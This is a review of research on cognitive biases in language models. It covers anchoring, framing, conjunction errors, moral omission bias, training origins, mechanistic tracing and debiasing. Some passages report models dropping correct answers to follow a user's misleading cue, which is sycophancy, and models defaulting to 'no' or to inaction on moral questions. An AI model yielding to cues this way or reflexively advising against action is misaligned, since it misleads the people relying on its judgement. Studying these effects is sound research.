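The belief result is based on more questions and larger differences than the preference result, where the small and large Claude models differ by a single answer. Three of the four large models gave mostly rational answers to the belief questions, but Meta's large Llama model did not. All of the models date from 2023 and 2024.

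A more human-like choice is not always a worse one. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* notes that people use mental shortcuts successfully in many situations, and proposes judging each bias by how well it works in practice. That defence is harder to apply to the two gifts, where the same person makes opposite choices between identical outcomes.

### Does thinking longer help?

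Psychologists often attribute biases such as anchoring to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If a reasoning model's written reasoning works like deliberation, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this with 30 pairs of prompts from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases.

The seven models came from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 each appeared in a thinking and a non-thinking version, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was paired with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.1 was compared with itself with thinking switched off. Kraishan limited thinking to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, where the model allowed it, and made 12,350 requests in all.

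In all four families, the reasoning models had slightly higher bias scores than their partners, ignoring the direction of the bias. The average difference was 0.031, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.010 to +0.074, so the data are compatible with no difference or a small one in either direction.

Bias also did not reliably shrink as a model thought for longer. This part of the experiment was less informative than its token limits suggest, because Kraishan found that most models' actual token use did not follow them. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between 1,000 and 1,700 whatever the limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens as the limit rose, averaging 437, 575 and 620, though it stopped well short of the higher limits. Its bias stayed level over that range. The experiment therefore covers fairly short reasoning and can't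 show what happens when a model works on a decision for an hour.

The direction of the biases was more surprising. The table compares Kraishan's averages with Malberg and colleagues' for the same six biases. The two teams used different formulas, so only the signs are comparable.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues, 20 models | Kraishan, 7 newer models | Kraishan's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
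| Framing | +0.41 | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |

Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes. Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing project because of the money, time or effort already spent on it. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

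Of the six biases Kraishan tested, only anchoring went in the same direction as in humans. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation went in the opposite direction in all seven models, but the evidence is strong only for framing. Testing six biases makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so Kraishan applied a stricter statistical threshold, which only anchoring and framing passed.

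The study's weakness is that it has only five items per bias. Asking the same question ten times shows precisely how a model answers that question, but reveals little about how it would answer others on the same theme. Kraishan points out that the direction was the same in all seven models, which would be unlikely if the choice of items alone were responsible. However, all seven models answered the same five items, so an oddity in one item could have shifted every model's answers in the same direction.

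A single extra instruction did at least as much for anchoring as extra thinking. Kraishan added a line telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, though the average fall was only 0.015, or about a tenth of the original effect. If the instruction did nothing, each item would be as likely to rise as to fall, and all five would move in the same direction with a probability of

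$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

So even a perfect result on five items could not meet the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test. A more sensitive test, which also used the size of each change, gave a p-value of 0.057. The instruction is easy enough to use that it is worth trying on more items, but two of the seven models did not improve, and most of the anchor's effect remained.

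Knipper and colleagues, in a study that Kraishan describes, did report a benefit from reasoning. Two reasoning models resisted framing better than the rest, but they showed no comparable gain on other biases. The two findings can both be right, because if a test counts only shifts in the human direction, a model that shifts the opposite way will look resistant.

Studies of anchoring disagree more directly, according to a survey in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Yiming Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and Takenami and colleagues found less in reasoning models negotiating a price. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they told the models to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

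### Problems with a right answer

Jhang's own experiments suggest one reason for the disagreement. They include some of the newest models in any published bias test: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, alongside the smaller Qwen3-8B and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The anchoring questions asked for facts that can be looked up. Each model saw one anchor 1.5 times the true value and another equal to the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt said that an unrelated random-number generator had produced them. Jhang measured the effect as

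$$A = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

A score of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and a score of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. If the true value were 300, the anchors would be 450 and 200. A model that answered 310 after the high anchor and 290 after the low one would score about 0.08.

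Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, nearly repeating the anchors. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small scores, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. But when Jhang screened the questions in advance, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many correctly that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. Someone who knows an answer has no reason to be swayed by a random number. Kraishan still found anchoring in every model, possibly because a marketing budget cannot be known the way a mountain's height can, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

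Newer models also do well when the answer follows from numbers in the question. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having it. Jhang gave models problems like this with the figures laid out plainly, and every model came close to the right answers.

Reasoning can help models with harder versions of the problems. In one version, Jhang worked the figures into a story and asked for a single estimate. The estimates from gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers, were off by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, while those from four models that don't reason first, including GPT-4o mini, were off by between 11 and 26 points. These models also differ from gpt-oss-120b in other ways, so a later experiment that compared each model with itself is better evidence.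 Jhang asked four models with no thinking phase either to answer immediately or to write out the arithmetic first. Writing out the arithmetic cut the average error on the probability problems from 5.1 points to 0.8.

Doing the arithmetic first also removed a framing effect. Suppose a treatment works for 35% of patients in a group that makes up 60% of the total, and for 55% of the remaining patients. The overall success rate is 43%. A prompt could instead give the failure rates, 65% and 45%, and still ask for the success rate. When the four models answered immediately, their answers to the two versions of such problems differed by an average of 9 percentage points. The difference disappeared when they worked through the arithmetic before answering.

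These results fit Kraishan's. Written reasoning helps when there is a calculation to carry out, but a manager choosing a budget has no formula to apply, and writing more about the decision can leave the anchor's influence in place. Bini and colleagues drew a similar distinction between beliefs and preferences.

The conjunction fallacy has become rarer in the most capable models. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans surveyed shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person had made 78 judgements of the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states or combinations of states. The researchers gave GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one participant. They asked for first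 impressions and let the model see only its seven most recent answers.

People wrongly rated a combination of two results as more likely than one of those results alone in 58.5% of judgements, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. More than a third of people's errors, but only 0.5% of GPT-5's, involved rating the combination as more likely than each result on its own.

Part of the gap may come from noise. Someone who thinks two results are almost equally likely, and moves a slider a little carelessly, will sometimes rate the combination too high without any faulty reasoning. Imannezhad and colleagues accept that GPT-5 may vary less from one answer to the next. GPT-5's most impressive result was that the chances it gave Biden and Trump in a state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by 25 points on average. But the questions about single states came first and there were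 only six, so GPT-5 could still see its figure for one candidate and subtract it from 100 to get the other. Neither explanation accounts for all of the difference, and GPT-5 still made a basic probability error in almost a fifth of its judgements about combinations.

### Moral choices

On moral questions, some models have shown omission bias more strongly than people do. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by doing nothing. For example, a parent might refuse a vaccine that carries a tiny risk and accept a larger risk from the disease.

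In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of others. When a dilemma set one moral consideration against another, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people.

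A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again, along with a bias that people did not share. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whatever the question. A model with this bias would advise silence if a user asked "Should I report my colleague?" but reporting if the user asked "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more everyday dilemmas.

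A model that reasons before it answers may be more likely to recommend action. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests for advice on each of two dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards a single person. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did so 99.2% of the time. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. GPT-4o never recommended this, but o1-mini did 40.1% of the time.

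Whether o1-mini is less biased depends on the moral standard. If only the number of deaths matters, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an improvement. But many people think it is wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley, however many lives it saves, and they would call the second result a new fault. The tendency to say "no" is easier to condemn, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on the question's wording.

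In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o also exaggerated a human bias. It judged people's competence from their faces, and the effect was larger than in human participants. The pattern held when the model rated faces on a nine-point scale instead of choosing between two. However, the researchers had told the model to rely on its instincts when unsure, so the paper doesn't show how large the effect would be without that instruction.

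### Memorised puzzles and changed wording

The Linda problem and its solution appear in many textbooks and articles. A model could answer correctly because it saw the solution in training, without being able to apply the rule to a new case. Its human-like errors could also come from the training text, which describes the mistakes people make.

Imperatrice and colleagues tested this on Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built to make quick decisions for other software. Jev receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each, rather than writing text. On a classic version of the conjunction problem, it chose the right answer in all 500 attempts. It chose the wrong answer in all 500 attempts at a version the researchers then wrote with the same structure, which asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist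 group.

Jev also put about 97% of the probability on the wrong answer, so a program that relied on its confidence score would have received no warning. People's overconfidence may have social causes, but Jev's comes from the probability it gives to its chosen option, because its confidence score only rescales that probability.

One altered question could have been unusually hard, so the researchers wrote 30 more and collected 15,000 answers. Jev got 54% of them wrong. It answered eleven of the questions correctly every time and nine incorrectly every time. The order of the options also mattered, and reversing it changed Jev's accuracy from 0% to 100% on two questions. Jev would have scored perfectly on a test that used only the classic problem, but Imperatrice and colleagues do not claim to have proved that it memorised that problem.

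Memorisation does not explain all of the newer models' progress. On the puzzles with tempting wrong answers, Jev solved three reworded versions as reliably as the originals. Jhang wrote new problems for the tests of base rates and conjunctions, and the models did well on them. One problem describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol put the chance at 2%, though the stereotype might have suggested a much higher figure. Across similar descriptions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its higher thinking setting rated the combination, on average, as less likely than its less likely part, as they should.

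The collection of Malberg and colleagues was new when they tested models on it, which protects their results from this objection. The objection applies more strongly to Kraishan's results, because the collection had been public for about two years by then. Malberg and colleagues had asked developers not to train on it, but nobody outside the companies can check whether they did.

A second objection is that small changes of wording can alter a model's answers so much that a bias score may reflect the prompt more than the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral views of language models were untenable. Imperatrice and colleagues saw a similar effect from option order when Jev chose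 between a safety programme that removed one risk completely and another that prevented more harm overall. Jev picked the more effective programme 99.6% of the time when it was listed second and 65.6% when it was listed first.

Researchers can control for order effects by reversing the options in half of the tests, as Malberg and colleagues did. Sensitivity to the description is harder to control for, because that is what a framing test measures. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a scenario in which everyone alive must pick option A or option B. Those who pick A always survive, and those who pick B die unless enough others pick B too. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the prompt described the choice in terms of the reader's own survival, and in 68.8% when it said that everyone would survive if more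 than half of people chose B.

The size of the shift varied between families. All three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek models' share of B choices rose only from 25% to 35%. The rules in the two prompts lead to the same outcomes, and Wang and Zhang treat the prompts as logically equivalent. But the first prompt doesn't mention the danger to other people who choose B, so the reader has to work it out. Some of the 64.5-point difference may therefore come from this moral consideration being explicit in the second prompt, and a person who changed their mind for that reason would not necessarily be irrational.

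### Are reversed biases an overcorrection?

Kraishan suggests that training may have made models overcorrect for human biases. Developers reward answers that sound rational, and a model that has learned to avoid a well-known human error might err in the opposite direction. Hagendorff and colleagues had already seen human-like errors fade between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and a reversal could continue that trend.

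In Jhang's test of hindsight bias, models seem to overcorrect. They first estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate session, Jhang told them that it had happened and asked them to set that aside and estimate how likely it would have seemed from the situation alone. People usually give a higher figure than they would have given beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower figures than their first estimates. Gemini's estimates fell by about 2 points with little thinking and 4 points with more. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points, so the instruction was part of the cause. Jhang leaves the rest unexplained and notes that the test items may have been in the models' training data.

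The idea fits some of Kraishan's results better than others. Kraishan points out that a perfectly calculating gambler who cared only about average winnings would also get a negative score on the loss-aversion items. Those items may therefore have measured skill at arithmetic, in which case the largest reversal in the table would not be a bias. This can't explain the framing result, because such a gambler would give the same answer under both descriptions and score zero.

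Jev's results suggest that the reversal of a human bias is not a fixed trait of a model. On the classic framing problem, describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by 34 points, which is the human pattern. On a reworded problem, the same change lowered it by 11 points. Training shaped both answers, so overcorrection alone cannot explain why the effect changed direction between the two problems. Jev almost always chose the safe option both times, so a test that recorded only its choices would have found almost no framing effect.

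The difference between Kraishan's results and those of Malberg and colleagues could likewise come from the models, the method or the items. Kraishan tested newer models, averaged ten varied answers to each prompt where Malberg and colleagues took one, and used five items per bias where they used a thousand. Running the older models on Kraishan's 30 items would help separate these explanations. If GPT-4o and its contemporaries also showed a reversed framing effect on those items, the items would be responsible. If they showed the human pattern, the case that newer training has reversed the bias would be much stronger.

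## Where do the biases of language models come from, and can they be removed?

A language model could acquire a bias at any stage of its training. The text it learns from in pretraining contains human errors, the people who write and rate example answers have their own preferences, and some quirks may arise by chance. The source of a bias matters for removing it, because changing the later training is far cheaper than pretraining a new model.

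### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated these causes using two pretrained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, while T5's developers had used Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into instructions with answers. The researchers measured 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' collection.

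The researchers first tested how much chance affects the biases. Training includes random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called a seed determines these choices. They tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the seed. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another. But the bias scores averaged over the three seeds resembled those of the developers' own tuned versions, with a correlation across biases of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, where 1 would be a perfect match. Chance therefore partly determines a bias score from a single training run, but it doesn't account for the overall pattern of biases.

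Next they swapped the data, tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. They treated each tuned model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so models with similar biases lay close together. Models tuned on the same data should cluster if biases come from the instruction data, while models with the same pretrained base should cluster if biases come from pretraining.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
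|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
| Random labels | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1. For a model at an average distance $a$ from its own group and $b$ from the other group, it is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the table gives the average over all models. Only the grouping by pretrained model scored significantly higher than random labels. A program that sorted the models into two groups without using their history also split them by pretrained model, with two exceptions. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers.

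Pretraining thus had more influence than instruction data, but models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment cannot show whether the pretraining text or these differences were responsible. The experiment swapped instruction data but did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### What tuning adds

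A year earlier, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, had reported that tuned models were more biased than untuned ones. They tested three biases:

- In the decoy effect, an inferior option changes the choice between two others. Someone choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60 becomes more likely to buy the $350 phone when a $438 phone, also rated 60, joins the list.
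- In the certainty effect, people give extra weight to a sure thing. They tend to prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice only multiplies both chances by four, so a consistent person would not switch.
- In belief bias, people accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. It is easier to see the flaw when invented words replace the diamonds and gems.

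The score for the certainty effect was 0.00 in the original GPT-3, 0.24 in a version with instruction tuning and 0.67 in a version that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback. Belief bias rose with tuning in all three model families tested. The decoy effect was less consistent. In T5, tuning raised the score from −0.15 to 0.20 when the decoy favoured the cheaper product, but lowered it from 0.02 to −0.18 when the decoy favoured the more expensive one. The tuned model already chose the more expensive product almost every time, so a decoy could not make it choose that product more often.

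Low scores before tuning do not always mean sound judgement, since the original GPT-3 nearly always picked the last product on the list, whatever it was. OpenAI never published everything that changed between its versions, so the rise from 0.24 to 0.67 may not be due to human feedback alone.

The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible, because one concerns how much tuning changes a model and the other concerns which models end up alike. The 2025 paper gives scores for both models before and after their original tuning:

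| | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Before tuning, all the scores were small. After tuning, the two models' scores had moved in opposite directions on the first two measures. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of OLMo still scored negative on these measures and most versions of T5 still scored positive. The pretrained model therefore largely determined the direction of the biases that tuning made visible.

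Two 2026 papers from one research group show how easily researchers can mistake the first of these effects for the second when testing a model. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a model gave up a correct answer when the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as "I think the answer is B". Four of five untuned models did so less than 4% as often as their tuned versions, which suggested that tuning had created the weakness.

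A few months later, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that this comparison was misleading. Most untuned models could barely answer questions laid out as a chat, so they had few correct answers to give up. When the questions came as plain text, untuned models often followed the misleading cues, and tuning made them do so less in four of six cases. In chats, tuning on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, produced the behaviour at least as strongly as tuning on 939,000.

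The last stage of training, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, then increased the effect of the cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Human raters were not rewarding the model for agreeing during this stage. But Meta's tuned version of the same pretrained model was less affected by cues, so the outcome also depends on the developer's methods.

### Human text, human raters and habits of prediction

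The clearest example of a bias copied from human text is stereotyping. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked social biases through more than 780 saved stages of various models' training. The biases appeared very early in pretraining and stayed largely stable, and later training shifted only some types slightly. The evidence on cognitive biases is less direct. The swap experiment suggests that they come from pretraining, but Itzhak and colleagues do not establish which features of the text, or of how developers select it, are responsible.

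The tendency to answer "no" to moral questions and the strong omission bias probably arise when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Cheung, Maier and Lieder concluded this in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* after comparing models with and without fine-tuning, which is any training after pretraining. According to 404 Media, the paper warns that the moral intuitions of the public and of developers can be a poor guide for AI. The biases may arise because raters liked cautious answers, which often advised against whatever the user proposed. If so, raters can give a model a bias that they do not have themselves. This is a guess, because the comparison does not separate the effects of ratings from those of instruction data.

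Other biases come from the way models predict text. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 chose the first option in 77% to 79% of multiple-choice opinion questions, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. The order of options affects people too, but the standard design of language models adds another cause, because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the second option in light of the first, but not the reverse. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, says that this design favours some positions regardless of the training data.

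A model may also give an answer a higher probability because its wording is common. One way to correct for this is to compare each answer's probability after the question with its probability after a prompt containing only the word "Answer:". Suppose the probability of "Option 1" is 20% with the question and 10% without it, while that of "Option 2" is 30% with the question and 20% without it. The question doubles the probability of "Option 1" but raises that of "Option 2" by only half, so the corrected choice is "Option 1". Itzhak and colleagues made a correction of this kind in their 2024 tests of untuned models.

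The effects of position and wording are easy to confuse. In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025) found that some effects earlier researchers had attributed to common words were due to position.

### How an anchor travels through a model

Researchers can also look for a bias inside a model. Text passes through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block that processes the result. Every part adds its output to a running total that later parts take as input, so each part can directly affect any later one.

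Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) searched for the connections that carry an anchor's influence in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. They gave these two models and their tuned versions 100 factual questions, each with nine numbers to choose from. Before each question came an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, containing a low number, a high number or a row of Xs. For one question, the right answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. The researchers subtracted the model's raw score for the anchor from its score for the right answer. A smaller difference, $m$, meant that the anchor had become more likely relative to the right answer.

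They then ran the model on the prompt with the Xs, but kept the resulting values only in a chosen set of connections. Everywhere else, they inserted the values from the run with the anchor. The share of the anchor's effect that the chosen connections account for is

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{chosen}} - m_{\text{anchor}}}{m_{\text{control}} - m_{\text{anchor}}}$$

If $m$ is 3 with the Xs and 1 with the anchor, and the mixed run gives 2.8, the chosen connections account for 90% of the effect.

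Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best method of choosing connections accounted for 92% to 97% of the effect, while the matching method for choosing whole parts, such as attention heads, accounted for only 60% to 71%. Some of this advantage is to be expected, since connections are smaller units and can be selected more exactly. But *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) also found that no single attention head was essential to anchoring in a different task, judging the slant of a surface in a picture. The study disabled each head in turn in two models, one with 576 heads and the other with 784.

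Low and high anchors mostly act through the same connections in a model. About two thirds of the 5% most important connections for one were also among the most important for the other. An untuned model and its tuned version shared nearly as many, but the differences could matter a great deal. For low anchors in the untuned Qwen model, the model's own top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the effect, but the top 5% identified in the tuned version accounted for only 29% of it. A repair designed before tuning might therefore target the wrong connections afterwards.

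Misleading suggestions act through a smaller part of the model. In three of the models that Gupta and colleagues studied in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the suggestion restored 69% to 92% of the lost correct answers. Resetting eight random heads restored at most 8%.

### Telling a model to ignore something

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to avoid a bias, and this works for some biases. When Huang and colleagues added prompts that warned models against each kind of bias, a score for independence from the order of the options improved by 40.5% on opinion questions, but accuracy fell by 4.4% on judgement biases such as anchoring. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that more detailed prompts reduced most biases by up to 14.9% but increased one, overattribution, by up to 8.8%.

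In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can disregard a person's race and gender. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also wrote a version of each decision without either detail, to show what the model would decide if it did not know them. The table gives the average gap, in log-odds, between the answers with and without the details.

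| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

If the chance of a "yes" is 50% without the details, a rise of 1.34 brings it to 79% and a rise of 2.49 to 92%. Every instruction moved the model's answers further from those it gave without the information.

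The instructions reduced some differences between groups. But they also shifted answers for everyone, often towards "yes", and sometimes reversed a bias. In one scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default and women when it was told to decide as if it did not know the applicant's gender. People also have difficulty ignoring what they already know, as hindsight bias shows.

Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that has never seen the information that could bias its answer. Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen a tool for sending a rewritten question to such a copy. If the rewritten question contains no trace of race or gender, neither can affect the copy's answer. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool in only 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. A third of GPT-4.1's rewritten questions and 78% of Qwen's still revealed the person's gender through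 a pronoun.

Software could rewrite prompts more reliably, but this works only for details that the question doesn't need. Software could remove a random number from a prompt if someone knew the number was irrelevant. A framing effect would be harder to remove, because the prompt has to describe the outcomes in some way.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tried a version of this with language models, asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. For the question about Tomasz the birdwatcher, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, and their weighted average was 1.9%, almost the same as its direct answer of 2%.

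The method helped some models and harmed others. It cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring score from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. In another test, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error by 4.2 points and increased gpt-oss-120b's by 10.7. Jhang had preregistered 45 tests, some on other questions, along with the smallest effect that would matter in each. Only the deterioration in gpt-oss-120b clearly exceeded this minimum.

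A follow-up experiment found that asking for weights caused part of the harm. Asking for weighted rather than unweighted estimates added 2.75 points to the average error on probability problems and widened the gap between positive and negative descriptions by 3.88 points. Using the weights to combine the estimates had little effect, since taking a plain average of the same estimates changed the results by less than 0.1 points.

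The order in which a model gives its estimates may also matter. In a small pilot with GPT-4o mini, the average error was 10.9 points when the model answered directly and 19.3 when it gave five unconstrained estimates. The error fell to 7.3 when the model first committed to one estimate and then listed five in ascending order. Each figure is based on only four problems.

Averaging is also of limited use here because the five estimates are not independent. The model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, and an anchor in the prompt can bias them all in the same direction.

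### Changing the model itself

If biases mostly come from pretraining, changing pretraining would be the most thorough remedy. Itzhak and colleagues suggest finding and excluding harmful examples, or penalising biased behaviour as the model learns, but pretraining was too expensive for them to test either method. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to alter a finished model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt.

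Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the activations for each kind and took the difference, $v$, as the direction of the bias. While the model was answering, they replaced its activations $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, biased answers fell by 26% to 32%. Llama 3.3 lost less than one percentage point, on average, across 25 tests of general ability. Qwen2.5 lost 19 points when the target was judgement biases, which needed a strong change, but only about one point when it was the habit of choosing the first option.

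Random directions worked almost as well as the learned ones, with only 1.6% less reduction, so much of the benefit may come from disturbing the model rather than from removing a particular bias. In their earlier paper, Gupta and colleagues got a clearer result with misleading cues. Subtracting a learned direction left most of the errors that the cues had caused, but it corrected 7% to 20% of them, compared with under 5% for a random direction, and preserved at least 90% of correct answers.

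More forceful changes can remove useful behaviour along with the bias. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues reduced the attention that Gemma 2, a small Google model, paid to the words "I think the answer is" and the option that followed. Cutting this attention to a tenth removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. The method cannot distinguish good suggestions from bad ones, and someone has to mark where the suggestion is before the method can be used.

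## Do AI systems have points of view of their own?

A point of view stays largely the same however someone is asked about it. Someone who opposes the death penalty will say so whether a survey lists "keep" or "abolish" first, whether the question is in English or German, and whether they have to tick a box or write an essay. Language models often change their answers to particular questions when details like these change. The general direction of their political answers has been fairly consistent, however, and is mostly left of centre by American standards.

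### Political slant

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, compared models' multiple-choice answers with US opinion polls and found that some models tuned on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal Americans. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reported a mock election in which 16 of 18 models consistently chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Versions without instruction tuning gave Biden fewer votes and were less slanted on policy questions, so the tuning seems to have strengthened the slant.

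The slant also appears in another language and in open answers. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found that six models from three companies all leaned towards the left and the Greens on questions about German party politics. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes a study in which Paul Röttger and colleagues asked models to write English texts about disputed issues. The texts were closer to Democrats' positions than to Republicans'. The same paper cites Tanise Ceron and colleagues, who found that most of the political material in models' English training data leaned left.

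But a model's stated opinion doesn't always predict what it does. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes models that expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to shift posts against it when asked to improve them. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the models simply judged articles relative to a left-leaning position of their own, they should have labelled neutral ones as right-leaning.

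*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven, so hostility from one party can't explain the result.

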